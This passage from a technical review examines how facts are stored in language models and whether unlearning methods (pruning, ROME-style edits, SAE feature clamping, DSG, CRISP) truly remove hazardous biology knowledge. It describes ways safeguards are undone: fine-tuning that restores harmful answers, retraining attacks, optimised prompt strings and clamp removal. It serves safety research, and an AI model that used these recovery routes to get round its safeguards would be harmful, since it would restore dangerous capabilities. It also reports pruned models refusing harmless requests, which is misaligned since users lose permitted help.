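The pruning removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. It greatly reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and largely preserved performance on general tests. Pruning weights chosen from malware examples alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harm rely on some of the same weights. The pruned models refused more often, including on some harmless requests for financial advice.

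The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Fine-tuning on a few harmful requests and answers largely restored their ability to produce harmful responses. A few examples could hardly have taught the models all the facts they then used, so most of those facts must have survived the pruning. Someone who tested only the models' open-ended answers could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

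As a control, Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to factual knowledge and could not separate that knowledge from the models' other abilities. The method could remove much of the tendency to produce harmful answers but not the facts behind them, which is the opposite of what unlearning requires.

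## Fact recall: shared retrieval steps and separately stored content

Orgad and colleagues scored each weight by its effect on the output. A weight can have a large effect either because it stores a fact or because it helps retrieve facts in general. Researchers who study fact recall try to distinguish these roles, mostly using harmless sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle".

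### From the subject to the answer

The standard account of recall dates from 2022 and 2023. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation to its value from the normal run. The indirect effect of that activation is

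$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle})$$

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

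Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the steps by which a model recalls a fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. First, early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name, such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" for "Joe Montana". Next, attention carries the relation, such as "plays the sport of", to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in higher layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

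The first part of this account has held up in other models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early MLP site in four newer models, two of which don't generate text strictly from left to right.

Some of the later steps serve many facts. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to the relation and largely ignore the subject. On a prompt that asks for a city, such a head would make many city names more likely, whatever the landmark. Disabling it to remove one fact would affect every prompt that asks for a city. But storage and retrieval aren't fully separate. Relation heads seem to depend more on the subject in larger models, and Geva and colleagues found that extraction heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their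 own weights.

### Changing one stored fact

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by rewriting facts. They treated the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory. The layer's internal activations at the subject's last token act as a key $\mathbf{k}$, and the output $W\mathbf{k}$ is the stored value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, their method, ROME, computes a new value $\mathbf{v}_*$ for the key $\mathbf{k}_*$ and sets

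$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the key $\mathbf{k}$ of another subject shows how much the edit disturbs it:

$$\hat{W}\mathbf{k} - W\mathbf{k} = r\,(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*), \qquad r = \frac{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{k}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

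If $r$ is 0.02, the other subject's stored value changes only 2% as much as the Space Needle's. Facts about unrelated subjects can therefore be quite separate, even though the edit can change every weight in the matrix.

Facts about the same subject are harder to separate. In a left-to-right model, the key at "Needle" can't depend on later words, so it is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's city or its height. For all such facts $r$ is 1, and the edit preserves the height only if the change in value doesn't affect the part that encodes height. ROME penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", which protects some of the other facts.

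A restricted fact and a textbook fact about the same virus would likewise share a key, so separating them would depend on whether the stored value encodes them along different directions.

### Editing the lookup or the extraction

If recall has a lookup stage and an extraction stage, editing the extraction stage could stop the model from giving an answer while leaving the fact in the residual stream. A differently worded question might then still get the model to state the fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024).

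One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained linear probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a faster approximation. They call these methods "output tracing" because both rank components by their effect on the answer. In most comparisons, the methods trained the same number of weights.

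In one test, they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
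| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt but chose it 76.7% of the time from a list of four. Training the lookup MLPs lowered the multiple-choice rate to 11.0%. Side effects on general knowledge were similar throughout, with MMLU scores differing by less than two points.

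None of the other athletes in this test play basketball, so a model that never answered "basketball" would get a perfect score without losing any fact about a particular player. Accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing suggests that some of the models were avoiding the word.

To close the loophole, Guo and colleagues ran a second test in which they trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where these models gave the new answer over 40% more often than the others. The researchers then retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. They report that this recovered up to 63% of the original facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Probes on the early layers still identified the original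 sport almost perfectly after the causal-tracing edits, but much less well after the lookup edits.

Similar tests used CounterFact, a dataset of general facts about people, places and things. Lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts about other subjects. Retraining recovered at most 7% of these facts whichever weights were edited, so this test couldn't show which choice was most robust.

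There is strong evidence for lookup edits over output tracing, but less evidence that choosing particular weights helps at all. In the retraining test on athletes, training the whole model, all of its MLPs or a random selection was competitive with lookup edits. The evidence that output tracing fails because it targets extraction is also weak. When the researchers trained masks to switch off about six million weights in the components chosen by causal tracing, the masks removed 0.15% of the extraction MLPs' weights and 0.13% of the lookup MLPs' weights.

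### Writing facts into known weights

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questioned whether causal tracing picks the best layers to edit. Methods for finding the weights that store a fact may fail because they pick the wrong weights or because the location doesn't matter. To separate these explanations in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) decided in advance where the facts would be stored.

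They used questions and answers about invented authors with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of learned vectors,

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

where the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input. The researchers first trained each model on the facts to keep. They then picked 10% of the vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ at random and trained only those on the facts to forget. Finally, they ran unlearning twice, once on the 10% that had learned the facts and once on a different random 10%.

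Whether training changed the right vectors or the wrong ones made no detectable difference. One score measures the trade-off between forgetting and retention, with higher values being better. On this score, Llama got 0.619 with the right vectors and 0.625 with the wrong ones under one common unlearning method, and 0.502 and 0.506 under RMU. Across four methods, two models and two scores, every p-value was above 0.3. With only five random seeds per comparison, these results don't rule out a small benefit from using the right vectors.

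The sum above shows how changing the wrong vectors can work. Suppose learning a fact changed $\mathbf{v}_1$ by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which adds $m_1\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the output. Unlearning can cancel this by changing $\mathbf{v}_2$ by $-(m_1/m_2)\boldsymbol{\delta}$, leaving $\mathbf{v}_1$ unchanged. But the cancellation is exact only for inputs with the same ratio $m_1/m_2$. If $m_1 = 2$ and $m_2 = 1$ on the training prompt, the change to $\mathbf{v}_2$ is $-2\boldsymbol{\delta}$. On a rephrased prompt with $m_1 = 2$ and $m_2 = 0.25$, that change cancels only a quarter of the fact's contribution, and the other three quarters remain in the output.

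Lee and colleagues scored the models' outputs in this comparison, so they could have missed facts that remained in the weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) examined the weights directly. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. They used gradient masking, which blocks updates to all but the chosen weights, to confine each group's details to its own random 5% of the weights in most layers. When each group had only 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorise enough of the details. The people to forget came from three of the groups and the people to keep came from the other three, so the two sets of details shared no assigned weights.

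The localisation score is the AUROC for identifying the forget groups' weights from how unlearning changed them, so a method that ignores location would score about 0.5. The table gives results for email addresses in the 7B model. OracleGrad is a simple unlearning method that Boglioni and colleagues restricted to the correct weights. The other three methods ran without that information.

| Method | Localisation score | Forget answers: tokens still correct | Retain answers: tokens still correct | Change in MMLU, points |
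|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

MemFlex and OracleGrad look identical on the last three measures, but MemFlex changed the right weights no more than expected by chance. The difference showed up when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other invented people's details and then prompted them up to 200 times for each unlearned address. Models treated with MemFlex or AlphaEdit output many of the addresses, SimNPO models output fewer, and OracleGrad models output the fewest.

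However, SimNPO was as robust as OracleGrad for phone and driver's-licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from the other methods, and the study did not test that objective on an equally large set of wrong weights. Some of OracleGrad's advantage could therefore come from its objective rather than from which weights it changes.

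Lee and colleagues have that control, but only Boglioni and colleagues tried to bring the facts back, and they did so without it. The two results are compatible if changing the wrong weights hides a fact as well as changing the right ones but leaves it easier to recover. Running the retraining attack on Lee and colleagues' two sets of models would test this directly.

Both studies forced the facts into chosen weights, and ordinary training may spread facts more widely. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) gives some evidence from two existing open models. It identifies vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. It finds that unlearning methods barely change these vectors, while directly ablating them removes the associated knowledge.

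### Location and entanglement

An engineer can find where a fact is stored without learning what else is stored there. How localised a fact is doesn't determine how entangled it is, meaning how much changing it affects other knowledge. A restricted fact might depend on only 1% of a model's weights, but if ordinary virology knowledge depends on the same 1%, removing the fact will damage that knowledge too. Conversely, a ROME edit can change a whole matrix to add a new fact and still barely affect subjects with different keys.

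LACUNA gives an example of facts that are entangled even though they are stored in different weights. The editing method AlphaEdit tries to protect retained facts by limiting its edits to directions that those facts don't use. Boglioni and colleagues found that when the facts to forget and the facts to keep came in the same question format, their activations overlapped too much for AlphaEdit to separate them. They therefore tested every method with different kinds of detail to forget and to keep, such as email addresses and licence numbers. This is easier than removing one virology fact and keeping another.

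### Dangerous facts and procedures

These recall and localisation experiments used facts about athletes, landmarks, invented authors and invented people. None used hazardous facts, so applying the results to pathogens or chemical weapons is an inference.

The inference seems fairly reliable for the retrieval steps, because a restricted question and a textbook question of the same form probably use many of the same attention heads. Damaging those heads would impair harmless answers, and the model might still reveal the restricted fact if the question were worded differently. The lookup stage is a better target, and facts about a pathogen that appears nowhere in ordinary science might be fairly easy to remove there.

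Most dangerous pathogens do appear in ordinary science, however, so the edits would have to separate facts about a single subject. Guo and colleagues tested for side effects on other athletes, similar facts about other subjects and general exam questions. They didn't report whether a model edited to remove an athlete's sport could still give the athlete's birthplace. That result would be closer to what an engineer would need to know before removing one fact about a virus and keeping the rest.

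It is less clear whether these findings apply to procedures. The recall experiments mostly asked for a single attribute, and Geva and colleagues examined only the first token of the answer. Explaining how to bake bread requires many facts about ingredients, temperatures and timing, as well as the ability to order steps and adjust them when something goes wrong. A model may store each fact separately, but there is no reason to expect it to store the whole procedure in one place. The same is probably true of a laboratory method. If one fact were removed, the model might be able to infer it from related facts. Removing the general ability to plan and troubleshoot would also impair the model's performance on every other procedure.

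## Switching off biology features in Gemma

Farrell and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model by changing the values of SAE features while it answered WMDP questions. If hazardous biology has its own features, suppressing them should lower the WMDP score without affecting the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Their 2024 experiments and two replies from 2025 carefully measured the drop in the WMDP score but hardly measured the effect on ordinary biology.

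### Choosing features and questions

The 2024 experiments used the chat versions of two Google models, Gemma 2B ("Gemma 1") and its successor Gemma 2 2B ("Gemma 2"), each with about 2 billion parameters. For Gemma 1, Farrell and colleagues used web text to train a dictionary of about 16,000 features at a layer halfway up the model. For Gemma 2, they used a layer 3 dictionary of the same size from Google's public Gemma Scope collection.

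To choose features, they discarded those active on more than about 1% of Wikitext tokens, ranked the rest by how often each was active on the WMDP biology forget set, and kept the top 10, 20 or 50.

This rule favours common features of biology writing over rare features of hazardous material. Suppose that a feature for cells and tissues is active on 8% of forget tokens and 0.5% of Wikitext tokens, while a feature for one hazardous technique is active on 0.2% of forget tokens and never on Wikitext. The rule would rank the cell feature far higher, even though the technique feature is much more specific to the hazard.

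To be more confident that a model wasn't guessing, Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. That left 172 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions for Gemma 1 and 522 for Gemma 2.

Some of these questions still test little biology. The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, so a model can score well by exploiting such patterns. Gemma 1 answered 39 of its 172 questions correctly in every order of the answer options even when the prompt contained only those options.

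They measured side effects by the increase in prediction loss on 50,000 tokens of web text and by accuracy on MMLU questions about US history, geography, computer science and human aging. They picked these subjects as unrelated to biology, and used only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices.

### Ablation and negative clamping

Farrell and colleagues use feature 9163 in Gemma 1 as a case study. The feature responds to text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation, which are all school biology topics, and it has no special connection to weapons. Its highest activation was 10.88 on the WMDP text and 2.6 on web text.

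They tested the feature on a WMDP question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct option, A, mentions selective pressure, and the feature was active mainly on that option. The unmodified model gave A a probability above 0.99.

Ablating the feature made no noticeable difference, and clamping it to −5 made very little. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A fell and the probability of C, a wrong answer, rose. Around −18 to −20, the probability of C was above 0.99. The loss on web text barely changed up to that point, and accuracy on the MMLU questions didn't fall even at −30.

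The model evidently didn't need this feature to answer the question. To see why a negative clamp could still change the answer, let $\mathbf{d}$ be the feature's direction, with length 1, and $f$ its value. Setting the value to $-c$ changes the residual stream by

$$-(f+c)\,\mathbf{d}$$

and ablation is the case $c = 0$. If another feature's direction has a cosine of $\kappa$ with $\mathbf{d}$, the readout along that direction falls by $(f+c)\,\kappa$. With $f = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, ablation lowers the neighbour's readout by 3, whereas clamping to −20 lowers it by 9.

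A strong clamp can therefore suppress related features that carry some of the same information, which may have happened here. It would also suppress nearby benign features. If this explanation is right, negative clamping works partly because of the overlap that makes precise removal difficult.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, that steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. Ablation, however, removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all of its features. By this standard, feature 9163 doesn't isolate the knowledge needed for the bat question. But Farrell and colleagues compare ablation with clamping in detail only for this feature and this question, which is weak support for their general conclusion that ablation is ineffective.

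It is also unclear whether the clamp removed any knowledge from the model. A model that had lost the fact should spread its probability across the options, but the clamped model put almost all of it on C. When Farrell and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the options, the clamp made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of them, about as often as guessing would. For other features and questions, the number of orders in which this happened ranged from 2 to 24.

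When Farrell and colleagues clamped randomly chosen features active on the same prompt, some had no effect on the answer and others changed it but caused large side effects. Only the biology-related features changed the answer with few side effects.

### More features, and unrelated directions

Clamping 10 to 20 features at once in Gemma 2 removed a substantial share of the 522 correct answers. Clamping 10 features added less loss on web text than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference to the MMLU results. RMU achieved similar forgetting with less damage to the MMLU answers, although it seemed to add more loss on web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the dictionaries or the intervention method would have to improve a great deal before SAEs could match fine-tuning.

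They also tested whether the directions of the clamped features mattered. A biology feature might only detect biology text, and any large disturbance might then be enough to spoil the answer. They kept the selected features as triggers but paired each with a randomly chosen feature. Whenever the biology feature was active, they clamped the random feature to a large negative value instead.

On Gemma 2, the random directions removed far fewer answers than the biology directions and added more loss, so the choice of directions mattered. On Gemma 1, the random directions worked as well as the biology directions. The two tests also used different layers, dictionaries and ways of choosing features, so the difference in results may not be due to the models at all.

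A 2025 reply from Khoriaty and colleagues suggests that the biology directions are unnecessary on Gemma 2 as well, at least with a strong enough clamp. They used the base version of the model, which has no chat training, and a dictionary at layer 7. They tried two kinds of conditional clamping, which applies the clamp only when a feature exceeds a threshold.

The first, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly above zero so that very weak activations don't trigger the clamp. Khoriaty and colleagues introduced it because they found feature values were rarely exactly zero, which is surprising for a sparse autoencoder. But the settings they list for their best Clamp Prime model include no such threshold, so its results may provide little evidence that raising the threshold helps.

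The other method, Refusal Clamp, checks whether any of ten selected features exceeds 0.05. If so, it clamps a different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500. The selected features are used only to detect biology, and the clamped feature has no obvious connection to it. The table shows accuracy on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions and on 725 MMLU questions from the same four subjects as before.

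| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, four subjects | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.60% | 57.10% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% | 0.8065 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% | 0.7964 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% | 0.8226 |

Refusal Clamp brought WMDP accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, without clamping any biology feature. It also lost more general knowledge than the other methods. The score in the last column, which Khoriaty and colleagues devised, combines the two effects:

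$$\text{alignment} = R_{\text{MMLU}}\,(1 - R_{\text{WMDP}}), \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.25}\right)$$

$R$ is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after the treatment. Refusal Clamp beats RMU by 0.016 on this score, equivalent to about four of the 725 MMLU questions. The two methods are therefore about equally good by this measure, and anyone who cares more about general knowledge would prefer RMU.

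### Clamping only on flagged prompts

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger improvement. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), uses the whole prompt to determine whether to intervene. They call the earlier approach static clamping because it clamps a feature wherever it is active, even in a prompt about something else.

DSG first gives each feature an importance score based on its squared activations:

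$$\text{importance}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[f_j^2\right]}{\max\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[f_j^2\right],\, \varepsilon\right)}$$

where $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For the biology test, the retain set was again Wikitext. Muhamed and colleagues kept the top 5% of features by importance, or about 800 of the 16,000. From these they chose the 20 with the largest average squared activation on the forget set.

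For a new prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens, DSG then calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of the 20 features is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of flagged tokens}}{T}$$

DSG compares this share with a threshold $\tau$, the 95th percentile of $\rho$ over the Wikitext passages. If $\rho(x)$ is above $\tau$, it sets all 20 features to −500 on every token, including those where they were inactive. Otherwise it leaves the features unchanged.

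Suppose the threshold is 20%. If 6 of a history question's 80 tokens are flagged (7.5%), the model answers it normally. If 32 of a biology question's 80 tokens are flagged (40%), DSG clamps the features on all 80 tokens.

The share of tokens flagged separates the subjects better than the number flagged. Muhamed and colleagues compared distributions by their total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Wikitext was 0.38 from MMLU and 0.90 from WMDP biology when measured by share, but 0.88 and 0.41 when measured by raw count, presumably because longer passages contain more flagged tokens whatever their subject.

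The threshold is set so that about 5% of Wikitext passages exceed it, and many of those are presumably about biology or medicine. This protects most of an encyclopedia, but there is no separate requirement that its biology articles be included.

Muhamed and colleagues justify the importance score with a theoretical model in which ablating a feature has an effect proportional to its squared activation. But DSG clamps features instead of ablating them. They note that under the same model, a clamp's effect is proportional to $(f_j + c)^2$, which hardly depends on $f_j$ when $c$ is 500. The score is therefore more useful for identifying features that mark biology text than for predicting how much each clamp will affect the answer.

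The clamp also changes every token of a flagged prompt in nearly the same way. If the activations are small compared with 500, DSG adds approximately

$$-500\sum_{j=1}^{20}\mathbf{v}_j$$

to each token's vector, where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. If the 20 directions were at right angles to one another, this vector would have a length of about 2,240. RMU has a similar effect on forget text, so the two methods may be more alike than their descriptions suggest.

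### The results

Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on the chat version of Gemma 2 with a layer 3 dictionary. They again used the 522 biology questions that the model answered correctly in every order, along with 275 cybersecurity questions chosen the same way. For each method, they report the settings with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of the MMLU answers.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU in the biology test | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU in the cybersecurity test |
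|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Static clamping | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |

Tuning is unlikely to explain DSG's lead. Muhamed and colleagues list up to 280 combinations of settings for RMU and 150 for static clamping, but only 48 for DSG. DSG was also less sensitive to the settings, with similar results for clamp values between −100 and −500 when it used 10 or 20 features.

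Much of the advantage comes from the gate, which checks the whole prompt. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped their selected features without this check, strong clamps removed the WMDP answers but also damaged MMLU accuracy. With the check, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99%. Their feature selection also helped, lowering WMDP accuracy by an average of 8% compared with Farrell and colleagues' selection at the same clamp strengths.

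The percentages look more dramatic than they would on the full benchmark because the test includes only questions the untreated model always gets right, which gives that model a score of 100%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against combining such figures with accuracy on the full benchmark. If a treated model guessed on the 751 biology questions left out of the test, RMU's 50.00% would correspond to about 35% on all 1,273 questions, and DSG's 29.64% to about 27%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 8.

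A low score doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge, either. The RMU version of Gemma 1 chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% for the untreated model, so some of its errors may come from a preference for one letter. Khoriaty and colleagues also tried to extract the answer to one WMDP question from their treated models by adding an optimised string of text to the prompt. Both the RMU and Refusal Clamp versions produced gibberish, which is consistent with a disturbance that prevents the model from answering at all.

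Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can keep the clamp in place, but customers may still be able to fine-tune the model. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by RMU or DSG on the WMDP biology test questions. Accuracy rose quickly with RMU and gradually with DSG applied only when the model was answering. When they also applied DSG during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance for about six or seven rounds before recovering, but MMLU accuracy fell somewhat. A later method, CRISP, trains the weights themselves to suppress features.

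### Biology against other subjects

The biology test covered the same four MMLU subjects that Farrell and colleagues had used. A filter that refused every biology question would therefore get an excellent result, with WMDP accuracy at or below chance and MMLU accuracy close to 100%, even though the model could no longer explain photosynthesis.

Muhamed and colleagues included college biology only in the cybersecurity test, where it replaced computer science. Each test therefore left out the subject closest to the knowledge being removed. DSG kept 100% of the college biology answers when removing cybersecurity knowledge, but the published results don't show how many it kept when removing hazardous biology, or how many computer science answers it kept when removing cybersecurity knowledge.

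Another of their experiments suggests that general biology features are enough to get a good score. They searched Neuronpedia, a website with automatically generated labels for SAE features, for the word "Biology" and took the top 20 results. Choosing features this way required no hazardous text. The labels include "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology" and "Biological and genetic terms or sequences", and none mentions weapons.

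With these 20 features, DSG still outperformed both RMU and static clamping on the biology test. Muhamed and colleagues had no retain set for choosing the threshold in this version, so they tried values from 10% to 90% and found that 60% worked best. They present the result as evidence that readable feature labels can guide unlearning without any training data. That seems right, but the result also shows that a model can score very well on this test by separating biology from history and geography. It is not evidence that the features separate hazardous from ordinary biology.

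Khoriaty and colleagues came closer to that comparison when they selected features. They compared the forget set with WMDP's own biology retain set instead of Wikitext, and discarded any feature active on more than about 0.01% of the retain tokens. The five features in their best Clamp Prime model have labels about:

- the coronavirus pandemic and related medical terms
- viral RNA
- viral infections and their effects on health
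- epidemiological factors in the spread of disease
- respiratory conditions and their treatment

All five subjects belong to ordinary medicine. Their features may have been chosen because the keyword filter used to build the retain set probably removed many harmless papers on viruses. General virology features would then be rare in the retain set and look specific to the hazardous papers.

The researchers' accuracy figures don't show how much medical knowledge the model lost. A footnote lists college biology among the subjects they used, but the MMLU average they describe covers only the usual four subjects. They acknowledge that using harmless biology as a comparison when choosing features may slightly inflate their method's score on subjects that touch on biology, such as human aging.

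The best evidence that DSG can separate closely related material comes from another benchmark, MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter texts. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on each collection and then tried to remove part of that material from the model. In the news test, the articles to forget and the articles to keep were all BBC articles from the same distribution. DSG lowered the model's score for knowledge of the forget articles by 98.5% and of the retained ones by only 4.2%. RMU lowered the two scores by 9.8% and 1.4%.

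These results are some evidence that DSG is more than a crude subject filter. But news articles often involve different people, places and events, so DSG could separate them using features for those details. Such features may not separate a restricted document from a textbook that describes the same virus in the same terms. In the Harry Potter test, the forget text was the novels and the retain text was a fan encyclopedia, so the two also differed in style.

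Researchers could fairly easily compare DSG's effects on hazardous and ordinary biology directly. They could apply DSG to Gemma 2, with the settings that gave 29.64%, and test it on the MMLU sections on virology and college biology. Those sections revealed RMU's side effects on Zephyr-7B, so they would show whether DSG does any better.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the dependence on classification explicit. Their method, ARIA, trains a linear classifier on SAE features and replaces the clamp with the response "I don't know" when the classifier detects forget material. If that response never leaks the knowledge, then

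$$\text{leakage} \le \epsilon_f L_{\max}, \qquad \text{damage} \le \epsilon_r U_{\max}$$

Here $\epsilon_f$ is the share of forget cases that the classifier misses, and $\epsilon_r$ is the share of retain cases that it wrongly flags. $L_{\max}$ and $U_{\max}$ are the largest possible leakage and damage in any one case. The limit on damage applies only to text like the retain set. If that set contains little biology, $\epsilon_r$ could be very small even if the classifier flags every biology question. Linear probes look better on easy benign examples for the same reason.

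### A standard score, and larger models

SAEBench turned Farrell and colleagues' procedure into a standard test. Farrell, Lau and Conmy helped to write SAEBench, and Karvonen and colleagues applied the full benchmark to more than 200 SAEs. For each SAE, the unlearning test measures accuracy on WMDP biology and some MMLU subjects while varying the highest activation rate allowed on Wikitext, the number of features clamped, and the strength of the clamp. A higher score means more forgetting with fewer side effects.

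A high score could therefore reflect good features for biology in general rather than for hazardous biology. The test is also narrow. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to use more unlearning datasets, but Gemma 2 did well enough on only one of them for a drop in accuracy to be meaningful. They recommend using larger models, or datasets better suited to small ones. Older SAEs with a plain ReLU did about as well on the test as newer designs.

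The score can also vary between similar dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares seven dictionaries for Gemma 2 that share a design but differ in the amount or selection of their training data. All seven reconstructed the model's activations about equally well, yet their unlearning scores ranged from 0.006 to 0.051. The dictionary with the most training data scored lowest. These dictionaries had roughly 1,400 to 2,000 active features per token, far more than the usual 20 to 200, so the scores may not be typical. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined several other SAEBench scores but left out the unlearning score because it requires chat models.

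The evidence from larger models is limited. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated some dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, but their main results come from the 2-billion-parameter model. Muhamed and colleagues left larger models to future work. ARIA used smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and tested cybersecurity rather than biology. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the DSG biology result on a larger model.

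A larger model might have more distinct features for hazardous topics, which would make them easier to target. But it would probably also store more information about each topic and have more ways to reach an answer, so suppressing 20 features might remove less.

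## Training feature suppression into the weights with CRISP

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove a clamp. In *CRISP* (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections), Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned the weights to suppress the chosen features without a clamp. They also tested the fine-tuned models' knowledge of school and college biology, which the clamping experiments had hardly measured.

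### Choosing features and training against them

CRISP compares a target corpus, which serves as the forget set, with a retain corpus. For biology, the target corpus was 5,000 research abstracts on expert-level virology, and the retain corpus was 5,000 on general biology. All the abstracts came from the WMDP texts and were cut to 1,000 characters each.

Let $\phi_i$ be the number of tokens in a corpus on which feature $i$ is active, and $A_i$ the sum of its values over that corpus. CRISP computes a count difference and an activation ratio:

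$$\Delta\phi_i = \phi_i(\text{target}) - \phi_i(\text{retain}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{A_i(\text{target})}{A_i(\text{retain}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ again prevents division by zero. At each layer, the method takes the $k$ features with the largest count difference and discards any whose ratio is below 3. The features in this table are invented, and each is equally strong wherever it is active:

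| Feature | Active target tokens | Active retain tokens | Count difference | Ratio | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 90,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 9 | Yes |
| Citations | 400,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 | No, ratio too low |
| One hazardous technique | 300 | 0 | 300 | Very large | No, difference too small |

The ratio excludes features that are common in all scientific writing. But like Farrell and colleagues' rule, the rule still favours common features over rare ones, so it is unlikely to select a feature for a rare hazardous detail.

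Training then minimises the chosen features' values on target text:

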